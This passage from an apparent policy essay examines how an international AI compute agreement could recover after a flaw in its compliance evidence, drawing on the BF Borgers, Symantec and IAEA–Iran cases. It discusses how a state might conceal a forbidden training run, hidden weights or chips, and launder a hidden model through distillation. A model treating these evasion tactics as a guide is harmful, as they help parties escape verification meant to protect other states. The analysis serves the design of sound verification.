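Most of this is cheap to store. One hash a minute from each of 100,000 chips comes to about 7 terabytes over four years, which fits on a few ordinary drives. Checkpoints are much larger and can take up terabytes each. A training run large enough to be forbidden that saved a 5-terabyte checkpoint every hour for 100 days would produce 12,000 terabytes, which would cost about $540,000 to store at the drive prices Baker and colleagues use. The run itself would cost about $140 million at their price of $2 per chip-hour.

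Traffic on the links inside a cluster is the exception, because nobody could keep all of it for years. Baker and colleagues estimate that a single tap there could fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds.

Privacy is a stronger reason than cost for deleting records. Some records contain medical questions or classified work, and Baker and colleagues suggest keeping such data only briefly, perhaps for days, if the verifier finds nothing wrong. *SciCheck* likewise lets a developer delete every segment that the random draw didn't select. Both rules work well while everyone trusts the checks, but if a flaw comes to light three years later, no one can go back and recheck the deleted records.

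A reasonable compromise would be a random reserve, which extends the earlier idea of choosing at random what a state may delete. Each month, after A has committed to its records, a random draw could select several hundred pieces for A to keep under joint seal. The number of samples B needs depends on the share of the records that a violation fills, not on how many records exist, so a few hundred pieces a month would be more than enough to look for a forbidden run years later. The reserve wouldn't help B investigate a suspicion about a specific record that A had been allowed to delete, and it would be too small to reliably detect violations that leave only a few traces. For those, the parties would have to choose in advance between retaining more records that contain their users' secrets and accepting that they may never be able to check.

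## How long parties should be given

Rebuilding evidence takes time, and when the researcher publishes the flaw, neither A nor B can prove much about its past compliance. If missing evidence counted against a party from that day, both would immediately be in default. The agreement therefore needs a *grace period*, a fixed time in which missing evidence of past compliance has no legal consequence. The duty to preserve records still applies from the first day.

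The grace period excuses only missing evidence, whereas a pardon would also excuse a forbidden run. If a defector brings B the logs of such a run in the second week, B can act on them immediately.

A grace period also doesn't pause the agreement's current duties. A still has to declare new training runs, admit inspectors, and replace or guard the flawed chips. A forbidden run could take A as little as 58 days, so three months without a working check would be long enough for a new violation.

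### What sets the length

A can order its companies to stop deleting logs within a day or two. Finding out what survives at each site, and what officials knew about the flaw, takes weeks. Sampling takes longest, mostly because the parties have to agree terms of access, set up the sealed room, find old chips of the right type and investigate samples that don't match. The computing is a small part of it, since a joint cluster could re-run the 149 samples from the earlier example in little more than a day. Six months might be enough if the parties built the equipment in advance.

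B has reason to want a much shorter period, because if A does have a hidden model, A may be using it to gain a military or economic lead that B could not reverse. Nobody knows how long it would take to gain such a lead.

A rough calculation shows how the two concerns conflict. Let *h* be the chance that a compliant state fails to finish its proof in *t* months, *r* the monthly chance that a hidden violation becomes decisive, and *D* the loss if it does. B suspends A's benefits if A fails, which costs 20 units if A complied, as before. With a 10.4 per cent chance that A cheated, the expected loss is

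0.896 · h · 20 + 0.104 · r · t · D.

This assumes that B can still prevent the harm by acting at the deadline. The inputs below are again illustrative.

| Grace period | h | Loss if r = 2%, D = 200 | Loss if r = 2%, D = 1,600 | Loss if r = 0.5%, D = 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 11.2 | 14.1 | 11.6 |
| 3 months | 25% | 5.7 | 14.5 | 7.0 |
| 6 months | 10% | 4.3 | 21.8 | 6.8 |
| 12 months | 8% | 6.4 | 41.4 | 11.4 |

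Six months is the best of these periods if a decisive violation causes a loss of 200 units, but one month is best if the loss is 1,600. A and B will probably disagree about the size of that loss, and therefore about the deadline.

In the last column, B still fears a loss of 1,600, but extra inspections and stronger defences in the first few weeks have reduced the monthly risk to 0.5 per cent. Six months is then best again, though only just. So B can afford to wait for the full proof if it gets some protection early, which is the main reason to stage the deadlines:

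| Deadline after notice | What each party must do | If it fails without good reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Stop deletion and exchange hashes of all surviving records | The joint body may draw an adverse inference |
| 6 weeks | Declare what it has, what it lost and what it knew of the flaw | It takes on the burden of persuasion for the undeclared part |
| 6 months | Complete sampling, re-running and replies to challenges | It takes on that burden for whatever it failed to produce |

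Three days is short but should be enough, because a hundred machines that each read a gigabyte a second could hash 12,000 terabytes of checkpoints in about a day and a half. Exchanging the hashes would expose any later tampering, like the tampering at the Moscow laboratory while the two sides were still arguing about access.

### The BF Borgers audits

On 3 May 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, barred the audit firm BF Borgers for issuing fraudulent audit reports, and about 180 companies learned that they could no longer rely on their audits. Debevoise & Plimpton's *SEC Charges Now Suspended Audit Firm BF Borgers* (2024) describes working papers that recorded planning meetings that never took place. One employee had entered the electronic approvals of three supposedly different people within seconds.

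Securities Lawyer 101's *SEC Permanently Bans BF Borgers and Its Owner Benjamin Borgers* counts at least 1,625 affected filings between January 2021 and June 2023, including 336 annual and 1,039 quarterly reports. BF Borgers had skipped a required second review for each one. An accounting professor told Bloomberg Tax that "those audit opinions cannot be relied on, period" (*Trump Media Auditor's End Puts Corporate Clients in Market Void*, 2024), though their unreliability didn't make the companies' accounts false.

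The SEC's *Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024) did not necessarily require companies to amend reports they had filed before the ban, although they had to consider whether particular reports needed correcting. For new reports, another firm had to audit every financial year and review every quarter included. A company waiting for permission to sell new shares had to replace the old audits before the staff would let it go ahead.

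The old reports could therefore stand, but companies couldn't use the old audits to support anything new. An AI agreement could likewise leave B's earlier findings of compliance in place but require A to rebuild the evidence for year two before citing that year to obtain, say, a lighter inspection schedule.

The immediate problem was the quarterly report, which most of these companies had to file by 15 May. A company can normally get five more days by notifying the SEC no later than one business day after the due date. On 20 May, when those five days ran out, the SEC extended the deadline to 30 days after the original due date, according to Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Issues Exemptive Order Providing Additional Time for Former Clients* (2024). The SEC's order (2024) covered only companies that had given timely notice between 3 and 16 May and were late because of the ban. The SEC reasoned that few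 auditors were available and that they might need to review earlier quarters too, according to CFO Brew's *SEC creates special filing extension for clients of sham audit mill* (2024).

Companies then had until 14 June, six weeks after the ban. Trump Media, the banned audit firm's biggest client, hired a new auditor within days. When Bloomberg Tax later checked the other clients, nearly 40 per cent had not announced a new auditor. The clients had no set deadline for hiring one, but a company without audited accounts finds it hard to raise money or keep its stock exchange listing.

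Ideagen's *Auditor changes roundup* (2024) counted 149 companies that left BF Borgers between April and June, and 47 audit firms that gained at least one new client as a result. Many companies were still looking for a new auditor. Accounting Today's *Collapse of BF Borgers unleashes flood of new SEC audit clients* (2024) reported that smaller firms took on much of the work, and that one of them, Bush & Gillespie, gained 14 former BF Borgers clients.

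The extension gave companies more time but added no auditors. A and B could face a worse shortage, because both would need the same few inspectors and sealed rooms at once. It would be fairer to start the six-month sampling stage only when the joint body has enough staff and equipment, with a deadline for starting so that a party can't delay it forever by withholding staff.

### Withdrawing trust from Symantec

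Browser makers have given websites much longer. A certificate authority is a company that vouches for a website's identity by signing its certificate, and a browser warns users away from sites whose certificates it doesn't accept. In January 2017 a public posting drew attention to questionable certificates from Symantec, one of the largest authorities. Google investigated and concluded that it could no longer trust the company's systems. It couldn't withdraw trust immediately because Symantec's certificates accounted for 42 per cent of certificate checks in the Firefox browser.

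Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set different dates for certificates from Symantec's old systems:

- Chrome would not accept certificates issued after 1 December 2017.
- Those issued before 1 June 2016 would stop working around 17 April 2018.
- All the rest would stop working around 23 October 2018.

Websites could replace their certificates in the meantime, but replacements from Symantec's old systems would also stop working in October. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* confirms that Google carried out the plan in these phases and spread the last one over several weeks.

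*Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (Markham, 2017) explains the dividing date. Since June 2016 Symantec had been required to enter every certificate in public logs, which gave outsiders a much better view of what it had issued. Older certificates lacked this safeguard, so they lost their trust first. B should likewise examine the poorly recorded years first, but it should not set A an earlier deadline for years in which neither state held the other's hashes. A website can replace an old certificate as easily as a new one, whereas A may need more time to rebuild a year with few records.

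Google also had to consider when websites could make the change. It had first proposed August 2017, and Markham, who worked for Mozilla, had proposed 1 December. Google rejected October as too soon and avoided December and January because many companies freeze changes to their systems around the end of the year. It reserved the right to move faster if it learned of new risks.

A suspect authority could try to evade a cut-off by backdating its certificates. When Mozilla set a cut-off for two other authorities, WoSign and StartCom, it threatened to remove them sooner if they tried this (SecurityWeek, 2016). Public logs make backdating much harder because the log's operator signs a timestamp when someone submits a certificate, and the browser can check that timestamp instead of the date the authority wrote.

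Chrome applied this check to another authority, Entrust, in 2024. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) set the cut-off at the end of 11 November and let earlier certificates keep working. CLOSURE's *How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors* (2025) explains that browsers can also set the cut-off in the past, just before a known theft of the authority's key. Archives do much the same with timestamped signatures.

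The logs help only if the browser requires certificates to appear in them. Ayer (2024), in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended*, pointed out that Firefox did not yet require this, so Entrust could have backdated a certificate and left it out of the logs. He also found that some other programs would reject every Entrust certificate, old or new, because they mishandled Mozilla's cut-off.

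For A and B, the hashes exchanged in the first three days can serve as the log. A record that matches none of them may still be genuine, but A has to explain where it came from.

### Admitting a violation during the period

Suppose A did make a forbidden run in year two. It has the six weeks for declarations to decide whether to admit this, and it will probably stay silent if the penalty for admitting is the same as the penalty for being caught. B has good reason to offer a milder penalty for admitting. B would learn that the model exists, where its copies are and how A forged the evidence, and it might never learn this any other way.

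One objection to leniency is that it rewards cheating. Suppose A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that reconstruction will expose the run, and exposure would mean a loss of 100 units. A's expected loss from staying silent is then 40 units. If admitting the run would mean a total loss of 30 units, including the loss of the model, A will admit it. The offer of leniency has therefore reduced A's expected loss from cheating by 10 units.

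Better drafting cannot remove this effect entirely, because a state that cheated will accept leniency only if it expects to do better than by staying silent. But the effect on deterrence in year two may be small. A state that saw only a 10 per cent chance of anyone exposing a flaw would have discounted those 10 units to one. A state that already knew of the flaw would have thought its discovery more likely, so leniency weakens deterrence most for the states most able to cheat.

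The objection is much stronger for violations that begin after the flaw is public. If leniency covered those, A could start a run during the grace period and admit it before the deadline. Leniency should therefore cover only violations that ended before notice. A might then claim that a recent run took place in year two, so A should have to support the date with records that match the hashes from the first three days.

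A could also admit a small violation to hide a larger one. Symantec first reported 127 suspect certificates, but the number grew to at least 30,000 as Google kept asking questions. Google said it lost confidence partly because Symantec didn't disclose problems until someone questioned it. An AI agreement could cancel leniency for an admission that turns out to be seriously incomplete.

Even if A fully admits the run, it shouldn't keep what it gained. A could avoid suspension or expulsion, but it would still have to accept limits on the model's use and pay for extra inspections. Leniency could also decrease over time, with the most for an admission in the first two weeks and none once B has challenged the records that would reveal the run. This would give A a reason to admit the run before it knows what B will find.

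Companies and individual engineers may deserve better terms than states. If an engineer can get immunity by reporting a secret run, A's leaders are more likely to be exposed, so the immunity strengthens deterrence rather than weakening it.

### Extensions

The SEC's conditions are a good starting point. A party should ask for more time promptly, and it should have met the earlier deadlines. The delay should have arisen because the evidence failed or because of something else outside the party's control, such as a shortage of inspectors. A fire at an archive might justify more time for the records from that site, but not for those from the party's other sites.

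Mozilla granted an extension on weaker grounds. In *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust*, it postponed the last step of distrusting Symantec certificates in Firefox because well over 1 per cent of the million most popular websites had not replaced theirs, even though replacements were free. The delay rewarded the websites that had done nothing, but it let Firefox users keep access to them. In an AI agreement, the other state would bear most of the risk of a delay, so A's slowness shouldn't count as a reason for an extension.

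The three-day deadline for preserving records should allow almost no extensions, because A doesn't need more time to stop deleting files. A can ask for more time to hash a damaged archive.

A and B should not decide extensions themselves. Each will need extensions, so they may trade them until the deadlines have no effect, or one may refuse every request to put the other in default. The agreement needs a decision-maker that, like the SEC and the browser makers, does not have to prove its own past compliance. A neutral chair of the joint body could grant one extension of up to 30 days at the sampling stage after hearing technical advice, and publish the reasons. Anything longer could require both states' consent and extra inspections in the meantime. The chair should also be able to shorten a deadline, as Google reserved the right to do, if new evidence suggests that someone is using a hidden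 model.

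## When the record cannot be restored

Records for part of the four years may still be missing when the last deadline passes. Suppose A deleted a third of its logs under a rule the agreement allowed, and nobody outside A held copies. Even with more time, A could open every site and let B question every engineer and still be unable to show what its chips were doing in a particular week of year two.

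Sometimes nobody can establish what happened during such a week. Re-running the work requires its original inputs, which may be lost, and the surviving electricity bill may fit a forbidden run as well as a permitted one. The engineers may have forgotten the details, moved abroad or died. If a company forged its attestations in secret, A's government may not know what happened either.

A joint body that can only answer "complied" or "violated" has to pick one even when the record can't settle the question. If B carries the burden of persuasion, the blank third of A's record counts as compliant, and people may soon forget that it was blank. A could cite those years when it asks for lighter inspections, and B's officials might stop looking for a hidden model. If A carries the burden, the same gap counts as a violation, which repeats the mistake made about Iraq. Whichever side loses, the parties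 also need an accurate statement of what they know.

### Three findings

The joint body could instead choose among three findings:

| Finding | When to make it | What should follow | What should not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance re-established | The new evidence brings the chance of a violation back to about the level the parties accepted before the discovery | A can rely on the period again, and extra checks on it end | Immunity if new evidence appears |
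| Unresolved | The evidence supports neither of the other findings | Closer monitoring, a search for anything that may still exist, and a review date | A declaration of breach, or credit for having complied |
| Breach shown | Evidence about A in particular meets the agreed standard of proof | The agreed penalties, and limits on whatever A gained | Penalties for breaches that nobody has proved |

In the earlier illustration, clean logs for two-thirds of the record lowered the chance of a violation from 10.4 to about 3.7 per cent. That is higher than the 1.1 per cent B used to accept but far too low to support a finding of breach, so whether A complied during the missing third remains unresolved.

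"Unresolved" can mean that the probability of a violation is anywhere from a few per cent to just below the standard for breach. The joint body should therefore also specify which sites and months are unresolved, how many chip-years they contain, and which way the evidence leans. If evidence about A in particular makes a violation more likely than not, B may be justified in temporarily suspending A's benefits, much as a sports tribunal upheld Legkov's provisional suspension while his case was pending.

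For centuries, Scottish criminal courts had a third verdict, "not proven", which acquitted the accused just as "not guilty" did. Critics said it left a stigma on the accused and gave victims no answer, and the Scottish Parliament voted to abolish it in 2025. An unresolved finding could leave a similar stigma, but it would be more useful in practice because a joint body can keep inspecting A, while a criminal court can't keep searching the home of someone it has acquitted. A more serious worry is that officials will use the finding to avoid an unpopular decision. Requiring them to name the evidence that would change their minds would make this harder.

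Each duty also needs its own finding. The IAEA uses safeguards agreements to check that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) cites two findings by the agency's board in June 2025. The board found that Iran's "many failures to uphold its obligations" amounted to non-compliance with its agreement. It found separately that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. In the terms used here, the first finding was a breach shown and the second was unresolved.

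The same pair of findings would suit state C from the earlier comparison, which kept its logs but refused to open them.

### How the IAEA lost track of Iran's programme

In a 2015 deal with six world powers, Iran accepted limits on its stock of enriched uranium and on the centrifuges used to enrich uranium. It also let the IAEA monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to abandon its commitments a year later. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran stopped honouring its commitments altogether on 23 February 2021, and in June 2022 it decided to remove all the monitoring equipment that the agency had installed under the deal.

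The IAEA relies on *continuity of knowledge*, the unbroken record of monitoring that lets inspectors vouch for a declared inventory. The agency lost that continuity for Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, two main centrifuge parts, heavy water (used in some reactors) and uranium ore concentrate. It has said that restoring this continuity will not be possible.

Inspectors still visited Iran's enrichment plants until June 2025, so they knew how many centrifuges Iran had installed there, but not how many it had made. *Reconstructing Iran's Nuclear Baseline* (Schiff, 2026) cites an estimate that if Iran built eleven centrifuges for every ten it installed at its declared sites from February 2021 to May 2025, it would have over 1,300 unaccounted-for advanced machines, enough for a small secret plant. Inspectors could count every centrifuge Iran showed them today and still not know whether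 these machines exist.

The second gap began on 13 June 2025, the day after the board's findings, when Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The agency then lost continuity of knowledge over the enriched uranium too. The uranium included an estimated 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The IAEA had verified 432.9 kilograms of it before the attacks.

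The IAEA said its loss of knowledge about Iran's uranium "urgently needs to be addressed", but did not call it permanent. This is probably because inspectors could still find and weigh the uranium, whereas they cannot go back and observe a workshop making parts in 2022. Schiff is less hopeful about some of the uranium, because inspectors might have no way to check a claim by Iran that it was buried beyond reach or no longer existed.

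Satellite images have helped only a little. They showed activity at the damaged enrichment plants, but the IAEA could not confirm its purpose without visiting them. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

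Unlike A and B's gaps, these came from refused access and war rather than from a flaw in evidence the agency had accepted, so the agency's earlier findings kept their value. Iran's case is therefore little help in deciding who should bear the blame for A's blank third, but it is more useful for showing what a verifier can do about a past it cannot recover.

### Starting again from a new baseline

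War broke out again in February 2026. Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026) reports that the next three months of fighting did little to change the agency's assessment. On 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum meant to lead to a final deal within 60 days.

Writing in early July, Schiff, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, urged American negotiators to secure three things in that time:

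- Iran should declare what centrifuges it had made and moved since February 2021, where the surviving ones were, and any undeclared plants it had built. Inspectors would check this against workshops, purchase records and interviews.
- It should declare all nuclear material it had moved or produced since June 2025, with the place, quantity and chemical form at each level of enrichment. Inspectors would visit suspected storage sites and examine transport records.
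- It should accept wider inspection powers, with the sites named in advance. These would include Pickaxe Mountain, a suspected enrichment plant deep underground that the IAEA has never inspected. Iran would also have to submit designs for new facilities as soon as it decided to build them.

She would tie early sanctions relief to specific steps, such as access to the bombed sites. The approach doesn't depend on Iran telling the whole truth, because even an imperfect declaration gives inspectors a starting inventory. If they later find a machine that isn't listed, they can show that Iran's written declaration was wrong.

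Schiff doubts that anyone could produce a complete account, even if Iran cooperated fully. Inspectors would have to count and tag individual centrifuge parts and the machines that make them. The strikes probably damaged records, and attackers killed key scientists. Iran probably also kept knowledge of the programme within small groups to prevent leaks, so even a government that wanted to disclose everything might have nobody left who knew how many parts a particular workshop had made.

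The diplomacy her proposals relied on soon broke down. On 22 June Vice President JD Vance had said that Iran had agreed to invite inspectors back (AFP, *Iran agreed to invite IAEA inspectors back into country*, 2026). But military strikes resumed at the end of the month (Ammon News, *US-Iran 60-day deadline for wider deal expires*, 2026). On 8 July, after attacks on three tankers and new American strikes, President Trump said he thought the memorandum was "over" (The Korea Times, *Trump says interim accord with Iran to end war is 'over'*, 2026). The 60-day deadline for a wider deal passed in mid-August without an agreement. An Iranian spokesman blamed American violations and denied that the memorandum contained any such deadline (Dincel, *Iran says 60-day deadline 'lost its relevance' after US ‘violations’ of memorandum*, 2026).

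In September the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Iran then offered to resume inspections, but only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, according to *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (Arms Control Association, 2026). The Arms Control Association expected Russia and China to block any action by the council. Iran's ambassador said that the strikes had made safe access to the damaged sites "materially impossible". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Western governments said in November that there was no technical obstacle. It also reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

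That month the agency asked for "incremental steps" towards access (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran's nuclear chief replied that the agency had no right to demand access until it condemned the strikes (JNS's *Iran*). At the end of November, Iran's foreign minister reported no new developments in the talks with the United States (Yeni Şafak's *Araghchi*).

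A new baseline therefore depends on political agreement as much as on inspection methods. Iran's government also has a reason to preserve uncertainty, which gives it leverage. A and B would be in a better position if their agreement already specified what each had to declare if verification failed. Otherwise, each might withhold its declaration to win concessions on other issues.

### Closing the file on Iran's past in 2015

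The IAEA had once set a date for closing an older gap. For years it had investigated whether Iran had worked on nuclear weapons, which Iran denied. In July 2015 the two agreed that Iran would provide its explanations by mid-August and the agency would deliver a final assessment by 15 December.

The assessment concluded that Iran had carried out a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued after that. It also concluded that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain technical skills. It found no credible indications of such work after 2009. The board closed the inquiry on 15 December.

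According to Schiff, critics said this met the timetable but left important questions open. Under one arrangement, Iran had collected its own environmental samples at Parchin, a site linked to past weapons work. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, argued that such procedures and the lack of interviews with key people undermined any definite conclusion.

In January 2018 Israeli agents seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents that described undeclared work on high explosives and detonators under Project Amad, Iran's past weapons programme. The documents added detail to what the agency had already concluded about the years before 2004. The archive also led inspectors to a warehouse at Turquzabad, where they found processed uranium particles that Iran could not credibly explain. The warehouse was probably the more important discovery, because it raised the question of where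 the material was now. The board later based its June 2025 finding of non-compliance on unexplained uranium traces at undeclared sites.

There was a good case for closing the inquiry in 2015. The deal promised immediate limits on enrichment and far better inspections, and an open-ended investigation might have held it up. Iran had little reason to confess to something it had always denied. Inspectors also had limited time, and most of the suspected work was more than a decade old.

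The argument against was that inspectors needed to know about the past to monitor the present. If they don't know who worked on detonators or what happened to the equipment, they don't know whom to question or which sites to visit. A fixed date also rewards a state that gives partial answers until the time runs out. Unanswered questions can damage the agreement later. Israel revealed the archive on 30 April 2018, eight days before Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal. He had other complaints, including the expiry dates on the deal's limits, so the archive may not have changed his decision.

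Closing the inquiry did not stop the IAEA from going to Turquzabad, because Iran's safeguards agreement remained in force. An AI agreement could copy this. On the agreed date, A would no longer have to answer for the blank third of its record, but B could still ask about a model or chips that might exist today.

### What a hidden violation could leave behind

Nobody can undo a training run from year two, so B mainly needs to know what remains of it. A trained model, stored as a file of numbers called weights, could still exist, and so could chips that A never declared.

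The chips resemble Iran's centrifuges. If A bought 10 per cent more than the 50,000 it declared, it would have 5,000 hidden chips, enough to complete a forbidden run in about 19 months. Those chips would need power and cooling, and newer chips would gradually make them less useful.

The weights are harder to trace than Iran's missing uranium. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. A could have kept another copy, so it can't prove that none is left, however much it cooperates.

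### Four remedies

B could accept the uncertainty. This imposes no immediate burden and avoids punishing A for deleting records it was allowed to delete. It also becomes safer if a hidden model loses its value. Suppose the largest declared run in year two was as big as the hidden one, and the largest declared run then triples every year. By year five, the largest declared run is 27 times as big as the hidden one, and the hidden model is probably well behind. But if the agreement were changed to cap every run at the year-two size, a hidden model might keep its advantage for much longer. Accepting the uncertainty also does nothing about hidden chips, which A could use again next year.

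Once the parties have replaced the flawed component, B could also search for present traces by sampling what A's declared chips are doing and looking for a model that A has never declared. If A runs the hidden model on 1,000 of its 50,000 chips (2 per cent), 149 random checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding it, provided each check would recognise the model. The two-terabyte model would fit in the memory of about 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. If A used only those 25, B would need about 6,000 checks for the same chance. If A kept the model on a drive in a safe, no number of checks would find it. A search can therefore rule out large-scale use on declared chips without showing that the model doesn't exist.

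A third remedy is to restrict models of unproven origin, whatever happened in year two. Each developer would have to show how it trained a model before running it at scale or using it for sensitive work such as cyber operations. A hidden model would fail this test, so A would lose much of the benefit of training one without anyone having to prove a breach.

The restriction would also harm honest developers. A's lawful models from the blank third have no training records either, and banning them would in effect be a penalty. A fairer rule would let each state register the hashes of all its existing models by the six-week deadline for declarations. Registered models without records could stay in use, subject to testing and a ban on the most sensitive uses. If an unregistered old model turned up later, A would have breached its duty to register, and B could prove this without establishing when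 A trained the model. Like Schiff's declarations, the register would be a statement that later discoveries could contradict.

A could still evade the rule by training a new, declared model on answers from the hidden one. The new model's training record would be genuine, so verifiers would also have to ask where the training data came from.

Finally, the parties could monitor more closely from a new starting date. They would recount every chip, match serial numbers against the sellers' records, and add a second source of evidence that doesn't share components with the first. This would make a new violation harder and another flaw in the evidence less damaging. It would also limit the growth of any hidden stock, because A would have trouble buying more chips or passing old ones off as new purchases. Closer monitoring can't show what A did before the new starting date, and monitoring at declared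 sites can't detect chips kept elsewhere.

| Remedy | What it can make good | What it cannot make good |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the uncertainty | Ends the dispute at little cost | Leaves any hidden model or chips where they are |
| Searching for present traces | Can expose large-scale use of a hidden model | Can't find an unused copy |
| Restricting models of unproven origin | Removes much of the benefit of a hidden model | Can't stop secret use on hidden chips |
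| Monitoring from a new date | Protects future evidence and limits hidden chips | Can't recover the past or the weights |

For an unresolved finding, the last three work best together, because a hidden model is much less useful to A if A has to keep it off declared chips and can't easily obtain others. B would still have to accept the remaining risk. In the earlier illustration, extra inspections were worthwhile whenever the chance of a violation was above 4.8 per cent. The chance for A's blank third is slightly lower, at 3.7 per cent, so B should choose less burdensome measures, such as the register of models, over years of intrusive searches.

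The extra measures also need an end date. Without one, "unresolved" would become a permanent penalty for an honest state that lost its records through no fault of its own. The joint body could review the measures every year and lift them once the chips from the blank period had left service and newer declared models had surpassed anything those chips could have trained. If A refuses access in the meantime, the end date should move later by at least the length of the refusal.
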